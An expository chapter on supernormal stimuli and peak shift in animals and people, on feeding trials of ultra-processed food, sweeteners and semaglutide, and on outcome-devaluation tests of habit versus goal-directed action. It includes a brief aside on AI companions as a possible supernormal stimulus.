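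Different parts of reproduction involve different mechanisms. Sexual desire responds to cues, and an aim such as having two children may come from copying other people. But once a couple have such an aim, they pursue it largely by planning, and the methods for avoiding a child are as new as those for having one. A couple may use the pill for ten years and then go through four cycles of IVF. Their goal has changed, but both times they represent an outcome and look for whatever means will bring it about.

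## Supernormal stimuli in animals and people

Couples who use contraception still respond to a real partner, but in other modern cases the trigger for the drive is itself artificial. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, first described such stimuli in birds and insects, and later writers have used the idea to explain human tastes in toys, art and television. The animal experiments are much stronger evidence than most of the human examples, though their results are less clear-cut than textbooks suggest.

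### Gull chicks and model beaks

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's beak, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip, and the parent then regurgitates food. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his co-workers held cardboard gull heads in front of newly hatched chicks, changed one feature at a time and counted the pecks. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its tip, even though it looked little like a gull.

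A separate experiment on the colour of the patch became just as famous, but its published accounts do not match the original data. Machteld (2013) recounts that Tinbergen left his data sheets in Leiden when he moved to Oxford, and that the biologist Carel ten Cate later found the mismatch. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed this on a flaw in his method, because he had shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures without running the corrected experiment.

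Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. Red again failed to come first when they showed the red model more often than the others, but it did come first when they showed all the models equally often. The other models kept their order. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most, so Tinbergen's guess was right, although for decades readers took it for a result. This loss of interest also shows that experience quickly changes even an inborn response.

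That replication tested the patch, not the rod. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a closely related species. In one experiment, 31 incubator chicks that had never seen a parent pecked 21.7 times in 30 seconds at the rod and 17.1 times at a model head. In another, with 22 chicks, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the head (20.9 against 10.4). In a third, the two drew about the same number. The effect is real but variable, and it may not hold for every gull species. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, tested an extremely long, thin bill on another species, and it did not clearly draw more pecks than the standard model.

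Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the model head one at a time. White stripes raised the pecking rate from 10.4 to 17.1 and a red beak raised it to 13.9, while a longer or thinner beak made almost no difference. The effect of the stripes is odd if the rod is an exaggerated beak, because no gull in this group has white stripes on its beak. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the rod resembles the parent's beak as a chick sees it from below, but a model of that view drew no more pecks than the ordinary profile.

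Chicks may see the rod as food rather than as a beak. Parents feed young chicks reddish, segmented worms, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peep at model heads but stay nearly silent while pecking at rods. Ross-Smith found some support for this idea but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system. If the food explanation is right, people who took the rod for a "super-beak" were wrong about the cue. A strong response to an artificial object shows that an animal is responding to some cue, but further experiments are needed to identify it.

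### Giant eggs and beer bottles

Ground-nesting birds will try to incubate objects that differ from their own eggs. An oystercatcher given a choice between a normal-sized egg and a much larger dummy tries to sit on the dummy. Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that ringed plovers, whose eggs have dark brown speckles on light brown, preferred dummies with black speckles on white.

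*Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes how herring gulls responded to a bright red wooden egg. Gulls sit on rounded objects and throw red objects out of the nest. The bird repeatedly began to sit down, then stopped and pecked at the egg. If it managed to sit, it settled, because it could now feel the egg under its body and the colour no longer affected it. A bird that represented the object as either an egg or rubbish would have had no reason to alternate between sitting and pecking.

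Tinbergen concluded that in such behaviour an animal reacts to "a bundle of sign stimuli" and not to an object. He also found that the effects of these stimuli add together. Male grayling butterflies chase dark, fluttering, nearby females, and a pale model that glided past drew few chases. Painting the model dark increased the chases about as much as making it flutter did. This resembles the weighted sum in the heuristic-bundle model, where a strong score from one rule can make up for a weak score from another.

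The best-known insect case comes from Western Australia, where the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were watching male jewel beetles in September 1981. The males were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that two males landed on a 375 ml beer bottle and tried to mate with it. The bottle was brown and shiny like the females, and had rows of small bumps that caught the light like the dimples on a female's wing covers.

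Gwynne and Rentz, who published their observations in 1983, then set four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two had attracted beetles, and six males mounted bottles in all. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that the beetles "did not leave unless displaced by us". One male had stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

This small field test shows that a bottle is enough to trigger mating behaviour and that males kept trying when they failed. It does not strictly show that males prefer bottles to females, because no females were presented alongside the bottles. The males had no effective way to check whether the object was a female, presumably because nothing but a female was so large, brown, shiny and dimpled in their ancestral environment.

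### Why exaggeration works

Selection can shape responses only to things that animals encounter. Oystercatchers do not lay giant eggs, so a hidden preference for them does a bird no harm, and selection cannot remove it. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, add that no brain could store a correct response for every possible stimulus. A sense organ with only 1,000 receptors, each on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity. Animals therefore have to generalise from familiar stimuli to new ones, and any way of doing this will be wrong about some of them.

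Peak shift is the best-studied example of such an error. Suppose an animal gets food for responding to a disc of size 5 and nothing for responding to a disc of size 3. Each experience spreads to similar sizes. The rewarded disc adds a hill of excitation centred on 5, and the unrewarded disc subtracts a smaller hill of inhibition centred on 3:

response(x) = exp(−(x − 5)²/8) − 0.6 · exp(−(x − 3)²/8)

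| Size x | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The response peaks near size 5.7, which the animal has never seen. Going from 5 to 5.7 lowers excitation by only 0.06, because the excitation curve is nearly flat at the top, but it lowers inhibition by 0.12. If the unrewarded disc has size 4 instead of 3, the peak moves to about 5.8, and if it has size 1, the peak moves to about 5.3.

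Hanson found a peak shift in pigeons in 1959. He rewarded them for pecking at light of 550 nanometres but not at light of another wavelength. Their strongest response moved from 550 to a wavelength further from the unrewarded one, and the shift was larger when the two training wavelengths were closer together. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, chicks also showed a peak shift, but theirs was smaller after they had learned a fine discrimination than after a coarse one.

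Subtracting one hill from another has another limit. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out that the resulting curve always comes down again, whereas responses to brightness or loudness often keep rising. They suggest measuring how far a new stimulus activates the same receptors as a familiar one. For example, a familiar sound might activate two receptors at 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying the activations receptor by receptor and adding the results gives its overlap with itself, which is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. A louder sound that activates the same receptors at 0.8 and 0.4 has a larger overlap with the familiar sound, 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.40, than the familiar sound has with itself.

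An animal's response also depends on what it has learned to ignore. Experimenters trained rats to respond to one of two noise levels, 78 or 87 decibels. The rats' responses increased in the direction from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one, even when the rewarded noise was quieter. An exaggerated stimulus therefore need not be bigger or louder. The plovers' eggs fit this account if the sandy nest floor is the unrewarded stimulus, because black-on-white eggs stand out from sand more than brown-on-brown eggs do.

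In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence from insects to humans and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. Psychologists usually study peak shift in learned responses, while ethologists usually study supernormal stimulation in inherited ones. Stimuli that increase the amount of stimulation can draw much stronger responses than familiar ones do, but those that only rearrange it, for example by changing the hue, draw slightly stronger responses at most. Exaggeration also has limits. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked most at rods about 3 to 4.5 mm thick and less at rods of 12 mm.

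An exaggerated stimulus becomes more of a problem when someone benefits from producing it. Enquist and colleagues simulated signallers that gain from a strong response and responders that are harmed by responding too strongly. The best effort for a responder was 0.5, but signallers kept evolving new appearances that drew more. When the signallers stopped evolving, the responders returned to 0.5. People who make toys or advertisements can change their designs within months, which is too fast for natural selection to adjust the response.

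### Experiments on people

Infant faces are the best-tested human case. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that features such as a round face, a high forehead and big eyes make adults want to look after a baby. Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) strengthened or weakened these features in photographs of infants, then asked 122 undergraduates how cute each baby was and how much they wanted to take care of it. The students rated the exaggerated faces higher on both questions than the weakened or unaltered ones. In a related brain-imaging study of 16 women who had never had children, exaggerated faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward.

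The babies in Glocker's altered images still looked ordinary, so the study shows that the response increases with these features but not how far that increase would continue. Gardner and Wallach (1965) used outline drawings of heads in profile and found that adults judged some shapes more babyish than a real infant's, even though their proportions were more extreme. They measured how babyish the heads looked, while Glocker measured how much people wanted to care for the babies. Neither study measured how much care people would actually give.

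Ross-Smith cites a study of faces as evidence that people prefer exaggerated features. Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 painted and drawn portraits from throughout art history with 289 photographs. Eyes and lips were rounder and taller in the art. But the lips were also narrower and the lower face was less round, so artists do not simply enlarge everything that might be attractive. The study measured what artists produced, not how viewers responded, and fashion or training could explain some of the difference.

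Paul Morris and colleagues (2013) tested whether high heels make women's walk more attractive even when viewers can't see the shoes. They filmed the same women walking in flat shoes and in heels, and showed viewers only moving points of light on the women's bodies. Both men and women found the walk in heels more attractive. Heels shortened the stride and increased the movement of the hips, which exaggerates differences between how women and men usually walk. The preference could be inherited, or viewers could have learned it in a culture where women wear heels to look attractive, and peak shift is compatible with either origin.

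Many popular examples have no comparable experiment behind them. The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* extends the idea to sugary drinks, huge-eyed stuffed animals, television, video games and the wars of the last century. Enquist and colleagues apply similar reasoning to advertising, because it uses large size, repetition and ornament as animal displays do. They also argue that artists keep inventing new ways to stimulate the senses, much faster than people could evolve resistance. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* uses peak shift to explain why a caricature of Richard Nixon can look more like Nixon than a photograph does. This is a plausible account of recognition, but recognising a face more easily does not mean wanting anything more strongly.

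AI companions may be a recent example of a supernormal stimulus. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argued in *Artificial Intimacy* (2021) that virtual friends and lovers engage the same psychology that people use to form close relationships. Unlike a friend, a companion program can respond at any hour and discuss the user's problems for as long as the user wants. But people might use one because it is cheap, private or the only company available. To show that AI companions are supernormal stimuli, an experimenter would have to increase a feature such as attentiveness beyond what human friends provide and find that attachment increased with it.

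### Knowing that the stimulus is artificial

A gull may mistake a wooden egg for a real one, but the undergraduates who rated photographs knew that there was no baby in the room to look after, and they still reported a stronger wish to care for the exaggerated faces. People who become aroused by pornography also know that no partner is present. A false belief can explain why an energy-seeking forager tries the diet drink once, but it cannot explain these responses. They depend on how the stimulus looks and persist even when people know what it really is, as they should if a local rule produces them.

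People's responses are less clearly mistakes. A male beetle on a bottle is missing chances to mate and may die there, while someone who smiles at a picture of a baby loses only a few seconds. The smile would reduce fitness only if it displaced something useful, such as care for a real child. Neither the infant-face studies nor the work on portraits and heels measured whether such responses do this.

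People can also come to prefer extremes by reasoning from limited experience. Evan Livesey and Ian McLaren (2009) taught people to tell apart two similar shades of green and then tested them on other shades. People's responses showed a peak shift early in the test, but as the test went on they came to fit a rule that people could reason out, such as "the bluer it is, the more it belongs on the left". People then responded most consistently to the most extreme shades, which they had not seen in training.

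The larger difference between people and beetles is what they do about the stimulus. A toy designer who predicts how buyers will react can enlarge a doll's eyes without feeling anything for the doll. Buyers compare models, save money and order from abroad. Other people arrange to encounter the stimulus less often. A man who wants to stop watching pornography may install a filter while he is calm, to block sites he expects to want later. He is planning toward a represented outcome, but his need for a filter is also evidence that deciding to stop does not remove the attraction. The beetles could not do anything similar, and Gwynne and Rentz had to take them off the bottles.

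On the content question, evidence from infant faces suggests that people are motivated by the cue itself. They are drawn to the look of a baby even when there is no baby to help, much as the gull is drawn to the look of an egg. The evidence for this immediate attraction is good, but the evidence about what people pursue over months or years is much weaker, because the studies use ratings and brain scans, which take only minutes. People also have other aims, some of which conflict with this attraction.

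The attraction to a supernormal stimulus fits the heuristic-bundle model, while much of the behaviour around it fits the explicit-goal model. Planning can serve the attraction, as when a collector spends years tracking down rare dolls, or restrain it, as when a parent locks a tablet in a cupboard. In both cases the cue stays appealing, and the plan determines how often the person encounters it.

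## Industrial foods and the drive to eat

Researchers can test the effects of industrial food on people more directly than those of any other modern stimulus, because they can weigh what someone eats at every meal and body weight can change within two weeks. The results support the idea that industrial food leads people to overeat, but irresistible taste explains less of the effect than popular accounts suggest.

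A meal usually ends before the body has absorbed most of the food's energy, so appetite has to rely on earlier cues, such as sweetness, fattiness, the effort of chewing and the volume of food in the stomach. People and other animals also learn to like the flavours of foods that gave them energy after earlier meals.

Industrial foods combine these cues in unusual ways. Nutrition researchers often use the NOVA classification, in which "ultra-processed" foods are industrial formulations of cheap ingredients and additives, such as soft drinks, breakfast cereals and frozen pizza. In *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, Oosterlinck and Segers (2026) report that these foods average about 2 kilocalories (kcal) per gram, compared with an estimated 1.35 for the Palaeolithic diet. People also take in energy from them about twice as fast as from unprocessed foods. Oosterlinck and Segers see ultra-processed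 foods as an extension of cooking and fermentation. They found no single property that sets these foods apart, but ultra-processed foods score higher on average and combine more of the properties at once.

One such combination is fat with carbohydrate. Few wild foods are high in both. The psychiatry professor Dana Small told Hathaway (2018) that breast milk is the only natural food that is, but acorns also contain plenty of each.

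People could overeat these foods whether they are pursuing cues or energy. A forager who planned for energy and feared a famine would also overeat doughnuts. Better evidence comes from changing a cue while keeping the available energy the same, or from removing the energy while keeping the cue.

### Feeding trials

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 20 adults on a hospital ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. They tried to match what they served, but some differences remained:

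| Feature of the meals | Ultra-processed | Unprocessed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per gram, including drinks (kcal) | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Energy per gram, excluding drinks (kcal) | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Energy from protein | 16% | 19% |
| Fibre per 1,000 kcal (g) | 21 | 21 |
| Speed of eating (kcal per minute) | 48 | 31 |

The first two rows differ because the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, which lowered the average energy density. The solid food was nearly twice as energy-dense.

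Participants ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg. Yet they rated the two diets as about equally pleasant and reported no significant difference in hunger or fullness. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, which at the speeds in the table adds 255 kcal over fifteen minutes of eating. They ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, and Hall and colleagues calculated that an appetite for a fixed amount of protein could explain at most half of the extra energy.

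Critics doubt that the effect lasts. In *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026) note that intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, and calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within two more weeks. Fourteen days of data are a weak basis for that linear forecast, and participants were still eating 459 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet in the second week. The menu also matters, because participants ate about the same amount on both diets on the one day a week they spent in a sealed chamber with its own set meals.

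*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) describes a smaller trial with a larger effect, in which nine Japanese men ate about 813 kcal a day more during a week of ultra-processed food. Louie objects that such trials compare whole diets, which differ in fibre, texture and type of food as well as processing, so they cannot show that processing itself caused the extra eating.

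Two later trials kept processing roughly constant and varied other properties. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two almost entirely ultra-processed diets. One consisted of foods whose texture slows eating, the other of foods that people eat quickly. The diets had the same energy density, portion sizes and taste ratings. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and the difference did not shrink over the two weeks. Body weight did not differ between the diets, although participants lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow one. The fast diet also contained more fat, so texture may not explain the whole difference in calorie intake, but the analysis did not attribute that difference to people's intake of individual nutrients.

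The other trial is Hall's follow-up to the 2019 study. Fortune (2025) reported early results from the first 18 participants, who ate about 1,000 kcal more a day on an ultra-processed diet that was energy-dense and "hyperpalatable", a term for certain combinations of fat, sugar, salt and starch. When the researchers changed those properties, intake came close to normal, even though more than 80 per cent of the energy still came from ultra-processed food.

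These trials are better evidence about cues than the original comparison. People seem to stop eating based on how much they have chewed, the volume of food and the time spent eating, and soft, dense food provides more energy before they reach that point. If appetite tracked energy accurately, texture would not affect how much energy people ate.

In the longest of the ward-style comparisons, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), Dicken, Jassil and colleagues delivered free meals to the homes of 55 overweight adults in England for eight weeks on each diet. Both menus followed official British advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05 per cent on ultra-processed food. Before the trial they had been getting two-thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food, so a healthier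 selection of it was enough to produce some weight loss.

Craving scores improved more on the minimally processed diet, but participants liked its flavours less. Ten people (18 per cent) dropped out while eating it, and nobody dropped out while eating ultra-processed food. Louie thinks commentators have paid too little attention to this difference. It is one of the trial's more useful results for the study of motivation, because the diet that was better for losing weight was also harder to stay on.

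A 2026 trial compared the body's response to a single ultra-processed meal with its response to another meal matched on a dozen nutritional measures (Dolan, 2026, *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*). The ultra-processed meal produced a larger rise in insulin and a slower shift toward burning carbohydrate. The body therefore responds to more than the nutrients on a label, but a larger insulin response does not show that people will eat more afterwards.

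### Fat, carbohydrate and dopamine

People may also want a food for reasons other than its taste. In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, DiFeliceantonio, Coppin and colleagues (2018) had people bid for snacks in an auction while scanning their brains. Participants offered more for foods containing both fat and carbohydrate than for foods containing mainly one of them, even when the foods were equally familiar, equally liked and equal in calories. The higher bids were associated with activity in the dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in reward.

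If people were bidding for energy or for conscious enjoyment, the bids should have been equal. DiFeliceantonio and colleagues suggest that signals from the gut add value to the combination of fat and carbohydrate. In rodents, fat and sugar act on the brain through separate pathways and have a larger effect together than either has alone. Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the human effect in people of healthy weight but not in people with overweight or obesity, so it may not hold for everyone and is hard to use as an explanation for obesity.

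A reanalysis of Hall's 2019 trial found the same preference at the level of whole meals. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, scored each food and each meal for how evenly its energy came from the two sources:

blend = 1 − |2x − 1|

Here x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat together. A food that gets equal energy from each scores 1, and one that gets 90 per cent of that energy from carbohydrate scores 0.2. The meals people assembled scored higher than the separate foods in them, so people were combining fatty foods with starchy or sweet ones. They also took in more energy at meals with a more even blend.

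The reanalysis suggests that people do not simply take the most energy-rich food available. On the unprocessed diet, participants ate 57 per cent more food by weight but got 330 kcal a day less from solid food at meals. They left pasta, cream and steak on the plate and ate large portions of fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues propose that people were seeking vitamins and minerals, which in unprocessed food come mostly from items low in energy. Manufacturers add these nutrients to energy-rich foods such as breakfast cereal, so people eating ultra-processed food can get the nutrients and energy together.

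We can't tell from the data what guided these choices, so they may not show that appetite matches nutritional need. Participants ate 99 per cent of the blueberries and only 25 per cent of the side salad, as we would expect if sweetness partly guided them. They may also have believed that vegetables are good for them. The result does exclude a crude rule such as "eat whatever has the most energy".

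Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and motivation, plays a large part in popular accounts of junk food. In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2024, published in a journal the following year), Darcey, Guo and colleagues measured dopamine responses in 50 adults. They injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, it displaces some of the tracer, and the scanner detects less binding. They scanned each person once after an overnight fast and once starting half an hour after the person began drinking a 418 kcal milkshake high in fat and sugar.

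Average binding was the same in both scans. Stimulant drugs typically lower it by 10 to 20 per cent and nicotine by about 5 per cent, so the scans could have missed a small response to the milkshake. Responses also varied widely. People who showed more dopamine release tended to eat more cookies at a later buffet, though this came from an exploratory analysis of several brain regions. *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023) reported a response, but it was a small pilot study. The larger study makes it unlikely that an ordinary milkshake has a drug-sized effect on the average person.

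### The dispute over food addiction

The psychologist Ashley Gearhardt has made the most detailed case that some of these foods are addictive. In 2009 she and her colleagues published the Yale Food Addiction Scale, which adapts the diagnostic criteria for drug addiction. Its questions cover, for example, whether people keep eating certain foods despite harm and have repeatedly failed to cut down. Darcey and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 per cent of adults in non-clinical samples meet its threshold.

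Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio later compared processed foods with tobacco. Officials in the United States classed tobacco as addictive in 1988 because people use it compulsively, it alters mood and it reinforces its own use. Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio added a fourth criterion, strong cravings, and argued that foods high in refined carbohydrate and added fat meet all four. Like these foods, tobacco is an industrial product that delivers its active ingredient quickly, and many of its users want to stop.

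Opponents reply that nobody has identified an ingredient that makes food addictive in the way nicotine makes tobacco addictive. Even *Ultraprocessed Food*, a 2020 article that calls such food addictive and toxic, says that fat does not appear addictive by itself. In 2014 Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues proposed the term "eating addiction" instead, because the evidence pointed to a behaviour rather than a substance. A 2016 review by Margaret Westwater and colleagues found that rats show addiction-like bingeing on sugar only when experimenters restrict their access to it. Darcey's result is evidence against the claim that milkshakes work like cocaine, but weaker evidence against a comparison with nicotine. Her study also excluded people with a history of disordered eating or addiction.

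Part of this disagreement is about what "addiction" means. Some eaters are clearly addicted if the word means losing control over something despite wanting to stop, but the evidence is poor if it requires a drug-like effect on dopamine. Hall's participants overate without reporting more hunger or pleasure, so people can overeat without being addicted. Even a diagnosis of addiction would not establish what mechanism drives the eating, because researchers disagree about whether drug addiction itself is habit or choice.

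### Sweetness without energy

Non-caloric sweeteners separate the cue (sweetness) from the outcome (energy) more cleanly than any other food. Diet cola is a real version of the forager's diet drink. People who have drunk it for twenty years still enjoy it, so a false belief about its energy content cannot explain its appeal.

It may also persist because cola often contains caffeine and because sweetness still predicts energy in the rest of most people's diets. FoodNavigator's *Fat-carb combo intensifies brain reward signals and triggers overeating* (2018) reports that participants in a study by DiFeliceantonio and colleagues judged the energy in fatty foods more accurately than in foods with carbohydrate. The researchers conjectured that sweeteners have weakened the association between sweetness and energy, but they had not measured how often participants ate the foods, so the idea remains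 untested.

Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) gave 641 Dutch children a daily drink for 18 months. Half the children got a drink with 104 kcal of sugar and half got one with sweetener. The children did not know which they had, so their expectations could not explain a difference between the groups. Those who got sugar gained 7.37 kg on average and those who got sweetener gained 6.35 kg. This suggests that the sweetener group did not fully make up the missing energy at other meals, as they would have if appetite tracked energy closely.

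Experiments on mice show that appetite follows more than sweetness. Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues (2020) offered mice a sugar solution and an equally attractive one containing an artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar. Sensors in the gut detect sugar and signal to the brain, but they also respond to a form of glucose that the body cannot burn. The gut signal is therefore another cue, closer than taste to the energy the body gets but still separable from it. The evidence in people is thinner. Darcey and colleagues mention a scan study of 19 adults that found no significant average difference in dopamine between a glucose drink and one with sucralose, a common sweetener.

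Unlike the forager who took the diet drink and went hungry, the person who buys diet cola wants sweetness without the energy, usually to keep their weight down. As with contraception, a modern product satisfies the drive while preventing the result the drive evolved to bring about. Sweeteners help only modestly with weight loss. The World Health Organization advised against relying on them for this purpose in 2023, after a review in which short trials showed an average benefit of about 0.7 kg and observational studies linked long-term use to higher weight. The observational studies don't show that sweeteners cause weight gain, because people may choose sweeteners because they are already heavier.

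### Appetite against a plan to lose weight

Dieters know their goal and can usually say how to reach it, but most regain much of the weight they lose. In Look AHEAD, an American trial of 5,145 overweight adults with type 2 diabetes, half the participants received intensive help with diet and exercise. This group lost 8.5 per cent of their weight in the first year. After eight years they were 4.7 per cent below their starting weight, while the comparison group was 2.1 per cent below. But among those who lost at least a tenth of their weight in the first year, 39 per cent were still at least that far below their starting weight at year eight.

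Appetite also rises when people lose weight without trying, so fading commitment may not fully explain the regain. David Polidori and colleagues (2016) studied 153 diabetic patients who took canagliflozin, a drug that makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. The patients lost energy every day without being directly aware of it, and their intake rose by about 100 kcal a day for every kilogram they lost. At that rate, someone who has lost 5 kg has to resist an appetite for an extra 500 kcal a day. Appetite therefore does respond to the body's energy stores, even though it adjusts poorly to the energy in a single drink.

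Semaglutide reduces hunger by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In a 2021 trial by John Wilding and colleagues, 1,961 adults with overweight or obesity injected either semaglutide or a placebo once a week for 68 weeks. Both groups received the same counselling to eat less and exercise more. The semaglutide group lost 14.9 per cent of their weight and the placebo group 2.4 per cent.

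Both groups had volunteered to lose weight, and the drug was assigned at random, so a stronger wish to be thin cannot explain the difference. In a more direct test of the effect on eating, John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave thirty people with obesity twelve weeks of semaglutide and twelve weeks of placebo. After semaglutide, they ate 24 per cent less over a day when they could eat as much as they liked, and reported less hunger and fewer cravings. When participants in Wilding's trial stopped both the injections and the counselling, those who had taken semaglutide regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost within a year.

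The simplest reading is that participants' goals stayed roughly constant while their drive to eat changed, and their behaviour followed the drive. The trials did not track goals closely enough to prove this, and nausea may have put some people off food. We also cannot tell from the drug's effect which model describes eating, because a planner who valued food less would eat less too. The effect does show that a sincere goal and good information often fail to control eating while appetite stays high.

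### What eaters pursue, and how

The drive to eat is directed at a set of cues that used to go with good nutrition. Diet drinks show that people value sweetness even without energy, and the texture trial shows that they do not adjust well when ease of eating changes how much energy they get. Appetite also responds to the outcome of eating, since it rises after weight loss, but it does so through signals such as hormones. A drug that imitates one of these signals can make a person feel less hungry whether their energy stores are large or small. Many people have also adopted an aim about weight, health or looks, which they may hold for decades without achieving it.

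Which mechanism best explains eating depends on the part of eating one examines. The heuristic-bundle model fits the amount people eat at a meal fairly well. Hall's participants did not choose to eat 508 kcal more, and chewing speed affected how much people ate without affecting how much they liked the food. Beliefs also have some influence on appetite. Alia Crum and colleagues (2011) gave 46 people the same 380 kcal milkshake under two labels, and ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates hunger, fell more steeply when the label listed 620 kcal than when it listed 140. The study was small and measured a hormone rather than how much people ate, but it is a reason not to treat appetite as a set of fixed reflexes.

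Satisfying the drive to eat and restraining it both require planning, as with other exaggerated stimuli. The same person may cross town for a particular cake and inject semaglutide on Sunday to be less hungry on Thursday.

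## Laboratory tests of habit against goal-directed action

Someone who crosses town every Saturday for a particular cake may be planning to get it, or may just be following a routine. An observer can't tell which from the trip alone. Experimental psychologists tell the two apart by making the reward worthless and checking whether the action continues.

### How outcome devaluation works

*Outcome devaluation* experiments make a reward worthless and test whether the trained action stops at once. Adams and Dickinson developed the method with rats around 1980. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, researchers either let the rat eat pellets until it is full or use a drug to make it feel sick after eating them. When the rat is returned to the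 lever, pressing no longer produces anything.

The pellets must be withheld during the test because, if they still arrived, the rat could find them unpleasant and gradually learn to stop pressing. Without them, it can stop immediately only by combining its existing knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its knowledge that pellets are no longer worth having. These correspond to P and U in the explicit-goal formula. A rat that has learned only the rule "press when the lever is there" keeps pressing, because the rule contains nothing about pellets.

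Rats trained moderately and rats trained extensively to press a lever for food look equally purposeful until the food is devalued. The moderately trained rats then press less, while the extensively trained rats go on pressing. Researchers conclude that repetition has turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

Habits in this sense are rules that an animal learns during its life, whereas a gull chick inherits its tendency to peck at a beak. Both kinds of rule fit the heuristic-bundle model, but each needs its own evidence. Even if people rarely formed habits, they could still have inherited responses to sweetness or infant faces.

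### The search for habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the same effect of training in humans in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. Participants in a brain scanner saw abstract pictures, each signalling that a particular button would earn either M&Ms or corn chips. They could press as often as they liked, and a reward became available about every ten seconds. One group trained for 16 minutes on a single day, and the other trained six times as long over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the buttons for three minutes, during which they received no food.

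The 16 people with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had just eaten. The 15 with three days of training kept pressing for it about as much as for the other snack. The groups were small, but for years this was the only experiment in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation.

De Wit and her co-workers tried five times to produce such an effect, twice by repeating Tricomi's procedure outside a scanner:

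| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press pedals to avoid noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
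| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | One day or three | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | One day or three | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

None of the experiments showed that longer training produced stronger habits. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74 per cent on the disconnected side and by only 2 per cent on the other. In New York, the three-day group had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, against 1,897 for the one-day group, and adjusted just as well. People in all five experiments still responded somewhat for the worthless outcome, especially in the two snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues warn that even longer training might have produced stronger habits, and cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit.

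Four laboratories then repeated Tricomi's task with 306 people, after preregistering their main analysis. Pool, Gera and colleagues reported in *Determining the effects of training duration* (2022) that the amount of training made no significant difference at any site. When they combined their data with the earlier studies that used the task, devaluation had a slightly smaller effect after extensive training (0.41 standard deviations) than after moderate training (0.54), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

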